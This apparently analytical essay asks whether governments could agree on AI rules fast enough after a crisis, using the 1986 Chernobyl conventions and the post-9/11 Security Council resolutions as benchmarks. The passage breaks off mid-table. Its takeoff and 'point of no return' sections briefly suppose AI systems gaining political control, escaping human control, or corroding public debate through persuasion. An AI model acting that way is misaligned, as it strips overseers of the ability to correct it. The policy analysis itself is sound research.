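# How fast states can agree after sudden crises, and whether an AI takeoff would leave them time

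## The question and the terms it needs

Governments write many of their international rules after sudden crises, and how long they take varies widely. In September 1986, five months after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, which requires a country to warn others when an accident may send radioactive material across its borders. It bound its first parties a month later. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after COVID-19 began to spread, and no country can sign it yet because one annex is still missing. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target for that annex.

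The same question of speed now arises for artificial intelligence. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that governments may make rapid progress on global AI rules only once a crisis has made inaction untenable. Other researchers expect AI to go far beyond human ability soon after roughly matching it. If both views are right, states would have to understand the crisis, agree on rules and put them into practice while those rules could still contain the new capabilities. Whether they could do so depends on how long they would take and how long they would have. Both are easy to measure wrongly, because a treaty is not yet binding when diplomats adopt its text, and an AI catastrophe may become unavoidable well before the damage appears.

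### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, whatever title they give it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for making one, and is itself an example of a slow treaty. The UN General Assembly first called for a conference in December 1966. Delegates met in Vienna in the spring of 1968 and again in the spring of 1969, and they adopted the text on 22 May 1969, about two and a half years after the call. The convention became binding on 27 January 1980, more than ten years after its adoption.

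Governments first decide to negotiate, choosing a forum and settling what the talks are for. They then draft the text, and do most of their bargaining over substance at this stage. Drafting the Pandemic Agreement took thirteen formal rounds, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025). At adoption, the negotiating states fix the final text. Under the Vienna Convention, all the states that drew up the text must agree to it, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of those present and voting are enough unless they choose another rule. Procedural clauses, such as those on how states join and when the treaty takes effect, apply as soon as the text is adopted, but the treaty's substance does not yet bind anyone.

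Signature usually comes next, and its effect depends on the treaty. In most major treaties, a state that signs promises only to consider the text at home. Until it makes clear that it will not join, it must also refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. If a treaty limited the training of AI models, that duty might already forbid rushing to finish a banned model, though lawyers could dispute this. The state must then consent to be bound, most often by ratification, a formal act that confirms the signature. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that this step gives a government time to win approval at home and pass whatever laws the treaty requires. Much of the delay between text and law is therefore deliberate.

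Negotiators can shorten the wait for an agreement to enter into force, which is when it becomes legally binding on the states that have consented to it. Under Article 12 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a state could consent by signature alone, and the treaty entered into force thirty days after three states had consented. The Pandemic Agreement cannot enter into force until thirty days after its sixtieth ratification. If a treaty has no clause on entry into force and the negotiators have not agreed on a date some other way, the Vienna Convention's much stricter default applies, and every negotiating state must consent first.

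However, a low threshold for entry into force can make agreement look faster than it was. A treaty creates no duties for states that stay outside it, so three small countries could bring an AI agreement into force without binding any leading developer. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the United States and China as far ahead of everyone else in AI. For an agreement on the most capable systems, the date it binds those two countries would matter more than the date it formally enters into force.

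A state can also commit to following a treaty before it has entered into force for that state, which is called provisional application. The 1986 convention allows any state to declare provisional application on signing or later. This is weaker than full membership because, under the Vienna Convention's ordinary rule, a state can end it by giving notice that it does not intend to become a party.

Implementation is the last stage, in which each government passes laws, names the officials responsible and starts doing what it agreed to do. How long this takes depends heavily on what the treaty requires. The 1986 convention requires each state to name a contact point that other countries can reach at any hour, which a ministry can arrange quickly. A treaty that required inspectors inside data centres would need people and equipment that may not exist when it takes effect.

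### Instruments that skip some of the stages

A non-binding instrument is a declaration, guideline or political commitment that creates no legal duty. Governments still have to decide to negotiate it, draft it and adopt it, but the process ends there, with no ratification or threshold to wait for. The *Treaty Reference Guide* notes that negotiators often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they are stating aspirations, as they did at Rio in 1992. But some declarations are treaties, such as the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong. Whether an instrument is binding depends on whether the parties meant to create legal duties. If they did not, a state that changes its mind breaks no law, so the agreement's strength depends entirely on its signatories' continuing interest in it.

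A Chapter VII resolution is a decision of the UN Security Council under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It can bind all member states without their individual consent because, when they joined, they agreed in Article 25 of the Charter to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. The Council's fifteen members draft the resolution, and their vote counts as adoption, consent and entry into force together. According to the UN's commentary, *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace*, the Council can also limit the duties it imposes to selected members, so in principle it could address only the states with advanced AI industries.

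Most Security Council decisions concern a particular conflict. Lasting rules on AI would need something closer to legislation. *Anti-Terrorism Resolutions* includes a definition by the international lawyer Stefan Talmon, who identifies such legislation by the general and abstract duties it imposes. An event may prompt these duties, but they apply beyond it and usually have no end date. The Council imposed duties of this kind on terrorist financing in September 2001. Such a resolution is hard to pass because China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto it. Once passed, it can oblige a government to enact a law that same day, but the government still has to write the law.

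### Shocks and warning shots

A shock is a sudden, visible event that makes governments consider action they had not been ready to take. Wilkinson and colleagues give examples of what an AI shock could look like, including a financial market that freezes as AI systems fail one after another, and a model failure that reveals how little control people had over a system they thought they controlled. They say such a crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens the actors who would otherwise block them. They claim only that crises often produce rules, not that the rules are good.

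An event is a shock if it suddenly alarms governments, whether or not it does any damage. A grave accident does not count if the company hides it or officials put it down to ordinary software trouble. Nor does a steady rise in capability, however large, that alarms nobody in any particular week. A laboratory demonstration that hurt no one could count if it frightened ministers with the power to respond.

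A warning shot is an AI-related shock that does limited harm and comes early enough that worse harm can still be prevented. Despite the name, it need not be deliberate. The term also involves a judgement about the future, because an incident qualifies only if governments still have time to act. Two identical incidents could therefore differ in whether they were warning shots, and observers at the time might be unable to tell.

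### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. In a fast takeoff, Bostrom wrote, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost", so states would have to rely on preparations already in place. A slow takeoff leaves time for ordinary politics, including several failed attempts at a treaty. Only in a moderate takeoff could the speed of a negotiation make the difference, and that range includes both the five months of 1986 and the five years of the Pandemic Agreement. Later writers often call a takeoff of a few years "slow", though on Bostrom's scale it is moderate.

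Bostrom's reasoning about speed rests on a simple ratio, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives as follows:

> rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Progress speeds up if the effort grows or the difficulty falls. Bostrom expected effort to grow, first because human-level AI would attract money and talent, and then because of what the book calls crossover, the point past which the system's own work drives most of its improvement, so each gain helps produce the next. If the gains come from AI systems improving AI software, without more chips, the result is called a software intelligence explosion.

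Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though a slow one could not be ruled out. The guide's writer was not persuaded and found the step before crossover the most doubtful. The argument needs either explosive growth while humans still do most of the work or a crossover that is near, and there is room to doubt both. The ratio describes what would make a takeoff fast, but it does not show how the two quantities will behave.

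### The point of no return

The point of no return is the moment after which no agreement could reverse or contain the capability gains, even if the harm has not yet appeared. The idea draws largely on *The date of AI Takeover*, in which Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the date to plan around is the one on which people lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. An AI system might take years after that date to gain political control of anything. Kokotajlo cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes the same point about climate change. Its effects lag so far behind their causes that the time to act can end long before the disaster.

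Harm can therefore come before or after the point of no return. If limited harm comes first, it may serve as a warning shot. But a dangerous system may also spread to so many owners that nobody could recall it, while life goes on as usual and the economic figures look excellent. A government that waited for visible damage in that second situation would miss its last chance to act.

Kokotajlo's examples of a point of no return show why the term needs a tight definition here. In one, developers have a superhuman system that nobody knows how to make safe, rivals are about to build their own, and too little time remains to convince them of the danger. In another, AI-driven persuasion has damaged public debate so badly that governments can no longer take the risk seriously. The obstacle in both is partly political, since an agreement might still work if states could reach it. If the definition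 already allowed for the slowness of governments, comparing the point of no return with the length of a negotiation would count that slowness twice. The test therefore has to be what an agreement could achieve if it were in place and working, regardless of whether states are likely to reach one.

Kokotajlo also warns that influence may be lost gradually over several years, so treating the point of no return as a single moment is a simplification. It is least misleading when that moment is taken to mean the latest time at which an agreement would still be worth having.

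### The timing condition

With these terms, the condition for a crisis agreement to come in time is short:

> recognition lag + time to agree + time to implement < time from the shock to the point of no return

Recognition lag is the time between the shock and the moment when the governments that matter accept what it means. The lag continues even after the shock is publicly reported if one government sees a loss of control and another sees a rival's excuse for holding it back. The time to agree starts when recognition lag ends, and it lasts until rules bind those governments through entry into force, provisional application or a Security Council vote. For a non-binding instrument, which is a weaker form of agreement, it ends at adoption. The time to implement then runs until conduct has changed enough to contain the capabilities in question.

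The sum treats the three periods as if each began when the previous one ended. In practice they can overlap, which makes the left side smaller. A government can prepare its inspectors while parliaments elsewhere are still debating, and some of the work could even be done before the shock. Meeting the condition also doesn't make an agreement a good one, since states could meet it with rules too weak to contain anything.

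Past crises seldom imposed a deadline of this sort. The 1986 convention dealt with the next nuclear accident, so it would still have been useful if it had arrived in 1990, provided no large accident came first. States finished it in five months, which shows how quickly they can move, but they didn't have to finish that quickly for the treaty to be useful.

The length of the takeoff can't stand in for the right-hand side of the condition, because a shock may come before the takeoff starts, while it is under way or when it is nearly over, and the point of no return need not coincide with its end. The point of no return could even precede the takeoff, if weaker systems had already made containment impossible. As an invented example, suppose a takeoff lasts twelve months and the point of no return comes nine months in. A shock four months before the takeoff begins would leave governments thirteen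 months, which is longer than the takeoff itself. A shock six months in would leave three. If the first alarming event came after ten months, the point of no return would have passed a month earlier, and even a binding resolution adopted the same day would be too late.

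## The 1986 nuclear accident conventions: five months from accident to treaty

The Chernobyl reactor, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread radioactive material across Europe. In response, governments negotiated two treaties at the Vienna headquarters of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, or Notification Convention for short, deals with warning other countries. Its companion, the Assistance Convention, sets out how a state can get help from others after a nuclear accident or another radiation emergency.

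| Date | Days since the explosion | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 1986 | 25 | The IAEA's Board of Governors decides that experts should draft two agreements |
| 21 July | 86 | Government experts start work in Vienna |
| 15 August | 111 | The experts agree on both texts by consensus |
| 22 September | 149 | The Board sends the texts to the General Conference, where all member states sit |
| 26 September | 153 | The General Conference adopts both conventions and opens them for signature |
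| 27 October | 184 | The Notification Convention enters into force |
| 26 February 1987 | 306 | The Assistance Convention enters into force |

The negotiation took 25 of the 153 days between the accident and adoption. Governments had spent about as long deciding to negotiate, and another two months passed before the experts met. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the Board's report on the drafting, lists experts from 62 states and representatives of ten international organisations. They worked under a Dutch ambassador, L.H.J.B. van Gorkom. At the closing session, Indonesia's expert called the pace remarkable because legal instruments between states usually take considerable time and energy.

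### What the conventions require

Under the Notification Convention, a state where an accident happens must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any state that the accident may physically affect. It must report what happened, when and, where appropriate, the exact location. It must then promptly share any information it has that would help other countries limit the harm. The duty covers reactors, fuel plants, waste facilities, the transport and storage of nuclear fuel, and radioactive sources used in medicine, industry or spacecraft. The IAEA passes the warning on, including to affected states outside the treaty.

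The Assistance Convention is looser. A state that receives a request for help must promptly say whether it can provide any, but it does not have to provide it. The rest of the treaty settles matters that states would otherwise have to work out during an emergency, such as who commands a foreign team, whether its members can be prosecuted or sued, and how its equipment gets through customs.

Neither treaty sets safety standards for running reactors or decides who pays for contamination abroad. Austria's expert regretted the second omission, and Luxembourg's expert thought it serious enough to make his government unlikely to sign the Assistance Convention.

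The central duty also has a weakness. A state has to give warning only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state. The treaty doesn't define that phrase. The Dutch expert pointed out that this left the government that had suffered the accident to judge, at least at first, whether the release was significant and whether it was likely to reach another state. That government may have the strongest reasons to play the accident down.

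Austria, Italy and Switzerland had proposed a more objective test, under which a state would have to warn others whenever an accident led it to take emergency measures to protect its own population. The Soviet evacuation of Pripyat, the town beside the plant, on 27 April would have triggered that duty. Some experts objected that the proposal went beyond the Board's mandate, and the text did not include it. The Dutch expert accepted the final wording on the understanding that it implied such a test anyway.

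### Text written before the accident

The drafters had earlier work to build on. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* traces the IAEA's work on emergency assistance back to a 1959 plan for helping member states after radiation accidents. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden signed an assistance agreement with the agency in 1963. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), a collection of legal studies, governments worked on a multilateral assistance agreement in the mid-1960s but gave it up as unattainable. In 1967 the IAEA instead circulated model agreements for states to adapt among themselves.

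Interest revived after March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States asked for a convention, but in February 1982 the Board agreed only to study the options. Governments saw the benefits of a binding treaty but expected it to take a long time, so they chose to develop voluntary guidelines first, recognising that negotiators might later base a treaty on them.

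Two sets of guidelines followed. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984), issued under the document number INFCIRC/310, dealt with help. The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), or INFCIRC/321, dealt with warnings. Experts from the Soviet Union and the United States took part in the work on both. The guidelines bound nobody, and appeared five to six years after the accident that prompted them. But much of their content went into the 1986 treaties, some of it nearly word for word:

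| Subject | Guidelines | Conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Which releases count | One that "might transcend or has transcended an international boundary" | One that "has resulted or may result in an international transboundary release" |
| How serious a release must be | It "could be of radiological safety significance" | It "could be of radiological safety significance for another State" |
| Weather and water data | Conditions "necessary for forecasting the dispersion and dilution of the release" | Conditions needed for forecasting the release across borders |
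| Who controls foreign helpers | The requesting state has overall control, and a person named by the assisting side directs its team | The same division of authority |

Article 5 of the Notification Convention, which lists the information a state must supply, closely follows the corresponding list in the 1985 guidelines. Both lists begin with the facility and the nature and time of the accident, then cover the release, the weather, monitoring results and the steps taken to protect people. Article 5 adds detail, such as the chemical form of the material and the height it reached. The guidelines recommended that states receiving the information keep it confidential, whereas the convention lets them use it freely unless the sender supplied it in confidence.

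The drafters kept the guidelines' description of what a warning should contain but dropped the most practical rule for deciding when a government had to send one. That rule tied warnings to the plant's own emergency plan. If the operator alerted the authorities outside the plant, and the emergency planning zone reached into a neighbouring country, that country was to be told at once. The guidelines also recommended joint emergency planning, with shared exercises and arrangements for evacuating people across borders, but this did not become a duty in 1986 either. Iran's expert proposed merely mentioning advance emergency planning as something states might arrange between themselves, and Iran withdrew the idea after the United States opposed it.

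Between the guidelines and the final texts, the IAEA's own staff, its secretariat, prepared working drafts of both conventions, which appear in an IAEA volume of documents from the negotiation. Australia's expert called the drafts invaluable, and Chile's thought the finished conventions were more comprehensive than the drafts. The experts could therefore spend their four weeks arguing over clauses that had already been drafted.

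It is hard to tell how much time all this saved. One comparison is with Three Mile Island, which led to no treaty even though the same organisation dealt with a similar subject. By 1986, however, governments had usable text and had also seen an accident in one country contaminate others. Either change might explain the difference, and most likely both were needed.

### An organisation already in place

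Governments also did not have to create a forum, because the IAEA already provided one. Australia proposed both agreements in early May, and West Germany pressed for special sessions of the IAEA's Board and General Conference. Both bodies had settled membership and rules, so nobody had to negotiate over who should take part. Van Gorkom and two of the three vice-chairmen were already in Vienna as their countries' permanent representatives to international organisations there. The ministerial special session in September gave the experts a date to work towards.

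The IAEA was also ready to start carrying out the treaties provisionally, before they were in force. In *Arrangements for Provisional Implementation of the Conventions Adopted at the Special Session* (1986), dated six days after adoption, the Director General told member states that the agency could adapt its existing structure to its new tasks.

### From three parties to the nuclear powers

The Notification Convention needed the consent of three states, followed by a thirty-day waiting period, to enter into force. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway gave their consent by signing it on the first day, so it entered into force as soon as the waiting period ended. The Assistance Convention had the same threshold but did not reach it until late January 1987.

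Argentina's expert disliked these clauses because a government would be bound if it signed without stating that it still had to ratify. He was also worried by the small number of consents, which he saw as a sign of the interests behind the convention.

The 184-day figure makes the process look faster than it was. Of the first three parties, Denmark and Norway had no nuclear power plants, and none of the three had nuclear weapons. According to IAEA treaty records, the convention took effect much later for the countries with the largest nuclear programmes. It bound the Soviet Union from 24 January 1987 (day 273), China from October 1987, the United States from 20 October 1988 (day 908), France from April 1989 and the United Kingdom from March 1990, nearly four years after the accident.

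Provisional application filled part of this gap by letting willing governments begin without waiting for their parliaments, though it had no effect on governments that preferred to wait. When the expert meeting closed, van Gorkom had said he hoped the General Conference would recommend it, and several governments adopted it when they signed. West Germany and Greece applied the Notification Convention provisionally from 26 September 1986, and the Netherlands did so from the day it entered into force. West Germany became a full party only in October 1989, and the other two in 1991, about five years after they began applying it. North Korea also announced that it would apply both conventions provisionally, citing the urgency of nuclear safety, and it has never ratified the Notification Convention.

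### The dispute over nuclear weapons

Delegates in Vienna argued hardest over which accidents the duty to warn should cover. Most wanted it to cover every nuclear accident, including accidents with nuclear weapons and releases from weapons tests. On 11 August, ten days into the final two weeks of bargaining, Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain formally proposed a text that would have applied to any nuclear accident under a state's control. Iran also proposed a text that explicitly mentioned weapons and tests.

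Two of the five nuclear-weapon states resisted. The United States argued that the convention should concentrate on reactors and fuel facilities because they posed the greatest risk to the public. It did not consider weapons accidents hazardous enough to justify detailed duties. Its expert said that until the day before the closing session, he had been under instructions to oppose even implicit references to weapons activities on national security grounds. India's expert answered that the nuclear powers would have almost nothing to report if such accidents were as unlikely as they maintained. He added that nobody was asking for military secrets, only for prompt notice that an accident had happened.

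On the last day, after consulting both sides, van Gorkom presented a new Article 3, under which states "may notify" others of nuclear accidents that the main duty does not cover. The nuclear powers thus avoided an obligation, but the other delegations got the subject mentioned in the text. They also got public assurances from the American, British, Chinese and Soviet experts that their governments would report weapons accidents voluntarily. The final session opened at 4:30 that afternoon, and by 6:25 the experts had approved both conventions.

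Many of the experts were unhappy with the drafts they had approved. India's expert said the drafts had "congenital defects" and that some countries would get what they wanted while the rest conformed. Spain's expert had repeatedly said that his country would not join without wider coverage, and Iran's had threatened to block the consensus, but both gave way. Japan's expert hoped governments would treat the voluntary article as a legal obligation. When India ratified in January 1988, it repeated its objections and explained that it was joining because all five nuclear-weapon states had given solemn assurances that they would report every accident.

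The compromise still placed some military activity under the main duty. Article 1 covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", and the Swiss expert welcomed this as the first multilateral coverage of military nuclear facilities. The drafters left only nuclear weapons and weapons testing to goodwill, because the United States would not accept a duty there, and they agreed on the rest.

### Why the Soviet Union signed

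The Soviet government gave the world good reason to want such a treaty by making no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, two days after the explosion. By then, instruments at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden had picked up the fallout. Yet the Soviet government supported the conventions from early on. On 14 May its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international regime for the safe development of nuclear power, and in August the Soviet expert presented the two drafts as the first steps towards such a regime.

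Soviet scientists then gave foreign specialists a long and unexpectedly frank account of the accident at a meeting in Vienna from 25 to 29 August. This probably improved the atmosphere at the special session a month later, but it can't have shaped the texts, which the experts had finished ten days before the Vienna meeting began.

Soviet motives can only be inferred, but the terms were easy to accept. The treaties dealt with future accidents and did not require the Soviet Union to admit fault for Chernobyl, compensate anyone or let inspectors into its plants. They also placed the same duties on its Western rivals. A state could refuse the clause that let others take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. The Soviet Union did so when it ratified in December 1986, and China and France did so later.

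It also wanted to protect its nuclear industry, as did the other countries that relied on nuclear power. Italy's expert warned that his government would find it difficult to go on developing nuclear energy without public support, and Indonesia's expert hoped the conventions would restore confidence in it. A quick agreement on warnings protected the industry and required little of these governments.

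### The notification duty in practice

Putting the conventions into practice took far longer than writing them. The first edition of the IAEA's operating manual for emergency messages dates from January 1989, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency volume. The national officials responsible for sending and receiving warnings did not meet together until June 2001. By 2005 the IAEA had a centre open around the clock, and in May of that year it ran an international exercise simulating an accident at Romania's Cernavoda plant, partly to find weaknesses in how countries exchanged information. The centre also handles events outside the strict terms of the treaties, including deliberate attacks.

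Tests on the scale of Chernobyl have been rare. When a tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011, Japanese officials informed the IAEA the same day. But the world already knew about the earthquake and tsunami, so Japan had little chance of hiding the accident. The case shows that the notification channel works when a government is willing to use it. It is weak evidence about what would happen if a government wanted to hide an accident, which was the problem in 1986.

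### The safety treaty that took eight years

Governments took much longer to agree on rules for building and running reactors, which might prevent an accident, than on rules for warning each other after one. They adopted the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* on 17 June 1994, more than eight years after Chernobyl, and it entered into force in October 1996.

About two-thirds of those eight years went by before governments asked anyone to prepare an outline. People had suggested a safety convention since the 1960s, but most states did not want to go beyond recommendations. Aircraft and ships had long had binding international safety rules because they travel between countries, but states had treated the safety of a power plant, which stays in one country, as that country's business. Chernobyl weakened this view but did not immediately overturn it. The IAEA revised its voluntary safety standards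 in 1988. The German environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, did not propose a binding convention until September 1991, at a conference in Vienna, and the IAEA's General Conference took up the idea that same month.

Drafting then took two and a half years. Odette Jankowitsch-Prevor, secretary to the expert group, describes the negotiation in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency volume. Here too the experts had a text to work from, an IAEA document on the basic principles of safety. But it was written for national regulators, and turning it into duties between states was difficult. The document also couldn't settle the political disagreements.

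The main dispute was over how much outside control to accept. Countries with few or no nuclear plants, most of them European, wanted detailed rules that also covered research reactors and radioactive waste. Some wanted compulsory safety checks by the IAEA. Countries with large nuclear programmes wanted a short statement of principles that applied only to power plants. Another dispute was over money and technology. China and many developing countries considered help with improving safety an essential part of the deal, but the major industrial countries did not want a duty to provide it. The industrial countries also worried about helping states that had made no binding promise to stay out of the nuclear arms race.

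The countries with large programmes got most of what they wanted. The convention covers civilian power plants on land. It requires each party to have safety laws, a licensing system and inspections by its own regulator, but it sets general principles and leaves the detailed standards to states. It covers radioactive waste only in storage and treatment facilities that are on a power plant's site and directly serve it. Its preamble calls for another treaty on waste in general, and states adopted one in 1997. The convention mentions technical co-operation as a goal but creates no separate duty to pay for it.

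No international inspector enforces any of this. Each party writes a report on its own plants, and every three years the parties meet to question one another about the reports. According to Jankowitsch-Prevor, the prevailing argument was that enlightened self-interest, reinforced by pressure from other nuclear countries, would work better than outside control. That may be true, but this approach also required the least of the governments whose consent the treaty needed most. This time the drafters made that consent a condition, so the convention could not enter into force until 22 states had ratified it, including 17 with at least one working reactor.

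Accident response and nuclear safety both had the shock of Chernobyl, the IAEA and a stock of existing text behind them, so those advantages alone can't explain why the 1986 conventions took only five months. Those conventions required governments to report an accident or answer a request for help, whereas a safety treaty required them to change how they supervised an industry every day, under foreign scrutiny. The drafters of the 1994 safety convention got agreement only after limiting what foreign reviewers could do.

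It is harder to judge how well peer review has worked. Three IAEA lawyers writing in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency volume argue that early pessimism about it was wrong. Attendance roughly tripled between the first review meeting in 1999 and the second in 2002, and many states began to publish their reports. By 2005 every country with an operating nuclear power plant had joined the convention. That year's review meeting concluded that all the parties present were complying, although the parties were judging their own compliance.

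## Security Council resolutions after 11 September 2001: binding rules in 17 days

The nuclear conventions bound each country only when it consented. Seventeen days after al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States on 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council imposed new duties on all 189 UN member states by a single vote of its fifteen members. Resolution 1373 obliged every state to cut off money for terrorism, change its criminal law and tighten its borders. States took much longer to carry out these duties, and lawyers have argued ever since about whether the Council had the power to impose them.

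### How a finding becomes a binding rule

Before the Security Council can act under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, Article 39 requires it to determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace, and the Council has stretched the term well beyond wars between states. Musmeci (2023) notes in *Taking Stock* that the Council applied it to the 2014 Ebola outbreak. In Resolution 2532 (2020), by contrast, the Council called COVID-19 only "likely to endanger" peace, which echoes a weaker chapter of the Charter.

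Once it has made the finding, the Council can order measures short of force under Article 41. Article 27 requires nine votes in favour and no vote against from any of the five permanent members. A permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain, a practice the International Court of Justice accepted in 1971. States do not need to ratify these measures, and under Article 103 their duties under the Charter override those in any other treaty, so a government cannot cite an earlier agreement to justify not complying.

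The verb in each paragraph of a resolution shows whether it binds states. The Council normally introduces a binding duty with "decides", according to *Before and After* (Rostow, 2002), an account by the general counsel of the US mission to the UN. "Calls upon" only encourages states to act, as Grodin explains in *Making the World Safe for Democracy*. Before 2001, the Council had issued binding orders only for particular situations. As examples, Powell's *The United Nations Security Council, terrorism and the rule of law* cites a 1977 resolution that banned arms sales to South Africa and two later ones on Afghanistan under the Taliban.

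### From the attacks to the vote

The Council met on the afternoon of 12 September and adopted Resolution 1368, which members had prepared in private beforehand (UN Security Council, 2001). They condemned the attacks as a threat to international peace and recognised the right of self-defence. They also called on states to do more against terrorism, but did not require it. The recognition lag was about one day, at least for the fifteen governments on the Council.

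France's ambassador, Jean-David Levitte, held the Council's rotating presidency that month and pushed for this speed. Jean-Marie Guéhenno, then head of UN peacekeeping, writes in an account published by the Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, that Levitte wanted the United States to turn to the UN instead of acting alone. Guéhenno agreed with the aim but was troubled by how casually the Council had widened the right of self-defence. Rostow points out that when members implied the right applied, they knew almost nothing about who had attacked.

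The United States then drafted Resolution 1373. PBS NewsHour's *United Nations Calls on World to Crack Down on Terrorism* (2001) dates the proposal to 26 September. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, presented it to reporters on the 27th, and Levitte called it a good basis for work, according to RFE/RL (2001). The Council adopted it late on the 28th. The fifteen members therefore consulted privately for about two days, or "barely 24 hours" according to Democracy Now!'s *Gandhi's Birthday, Part II* (2001). The Council publishes no minutes of such talks, so outsiders can't tell what the other fourteen members changed, or how much Washington had already cleared with them while writing the draft.

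The public meeting lasted five minutes, from 9.55 p.m. to 10 p.m., according to the official record of the UN Security Council's *4385th meeting* (2001). (A UN press release puts it almost an hour later and gives its length as three minutes.) Levitte asked whether anyone objected to a vote, all fifteen members raised their hands in favour, and nobody made a speech. The other 174 member states had no formal chance to comment, and some thought the whole General Assembly should have considered the resolution. Britain's ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, answered that the threat was real and immediate.

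The shock explains much of this speed. In 2002, Rostow doubted whether the Council could have passed a similar text even a few weeks later. But as in 1986, the drafters could also draw on earlier work. In October 1999, Resolution 1267 had ordered all states to freeze the Taliban's assets and created a committee of all fifteen Council members to oversee compliance. Resolution 1373 used the same kind of committee and took much of its financial content from a treaty that was not yet in force.

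### Duties taken from an unfinished treaty

The binding paragraphs of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373 (2001)* require every state to:

- make it a crime to provide or collect money for terrorist acts
- freeze without delay the assets of people who commit or attempt such acts, and of the organisations they control
- stop anyone in its territory from supplying them with money or financial services
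- suppress recruitment, cut off weapons and refuse safe haven
- bring those responsible to justice, under laws that treat terrorist acts as serious crimes
- warn other states of planned attacks and help with their criminal investigations
- control its borders and prevent the forgery of travel documents.

None of these duties has an end date. In other paragraphs, the Council only called on states to exchange more intelligence, check asylum seekers for links to terrorism and join existing terrorism treaties.

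The financial duties come largely from the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism, which the General Assembly had adopted in December 1999. The resolution describes the crime of funding terrorism in nearly the same words as the convention. Musmeci finds that only four states were parties to the convention in September 2001, too few for it to enter into force. The Council thus made these duties binding on all 189 UN member states before the convention itself was in force.

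The Council did not order states to join the convention itself. Szasz (2002), in *The Security Council Starts Legislating*, observes that it had always been reluctant to do this. Even in the severe terms it set for Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, it only "invited" Iraq to ratify the treaty banning biological weapons.

The United States was not one of the four. It had signed the convention early and promoted it actively, but had not yet sent it to the Senate when it proposed Resolution 1373. According to Szasz, the president signed the necessary legislation on 25 June 2002, and the United States ratified the convention the next day, nine months after the Council's vote. Under the treaty alone, the United States would not have been bound by the new rules until then. The convention now has 188 parties, and Musmeci credits the resolution for the increase.

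### Ninety days to report, years to comply

The resolution created a Counter-Terrorism Committee of all fifteen Council members to monitor how states carried it out. States had 90 days, until 27 December 2001, to send a first report. The resolution "calls upon" states to report, so the deadline was formally a request, but the Committee treated it as a requirement.

Many governments missed the deadline. By 27 February 2002, two months after it, 137 of 189 states had reported to the Committee. In *Countering Terrorism*, a talk he gave while chairing the Committee, Greenstock (2002) called this the best response any UN resolution had received, explaining that a programme normally counts as a success if half the members answer. Rostow adds that almost all had reported by the end of the first year. Japan's report is dated the day of the deadline. Afghanistan, where the Taliban had just lost power,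 reported in June 2002.

However, the reports are weak evidence of compliance. One country sent 58 single-spaced pages, enough for the Committee to discuss details of its banking system, while others sent only brief outlines. Some states claimed that money laundering did not happen in their territory because it was illegal. The Committee's independent experts would then ask how the authorities enforced the law, which started another exchange of letters. Because the Committee never certified that a state had done enough, nobody can say when any state reached full compliance.

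The Committee also had few ways to pressure states. Greenstock acknowledged that the duty was mandatory but said of member states, "we cannot compel them". He relied on persuasion, offers of technical help and regular open briefings. In 2003 the Council was still admonishing governments that had sent no reports. In 2004 it set up another body to help the Committee because monitoring had run into difficulties.

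Some states did change their laws quickly. *Anti-Terrorism Resolutions* recounts that when India's government introduced what became the Prevention of Terrorism Act 2002, the home minister, L.K. Advani, told parliament that Resolution 1373 made passing it a duty to the international community. The resolution therefore mattered in a national debate, but it is less clear that it caused the law, because a government that wanted wider police powers anyway would have had good reason to cite an outside obligation.

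### Resolution 1540: seven months without a comparable shock

In April 2004 the Council used the same power to deal with weapons of mass destruction. Resolution 1540 requires every state to ban non-state groups from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to control materials and exports that could help those groups. Existing treaties had left this gap because they dealt mainly with governments. The United States again led the effort, but no attack had just happened, and months of consultation came before the vote.

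| | Resolution 1373 | Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | The attacks of 11 September 2001 | A speech by President George W. Bush to the General Assembly in September 2003 |
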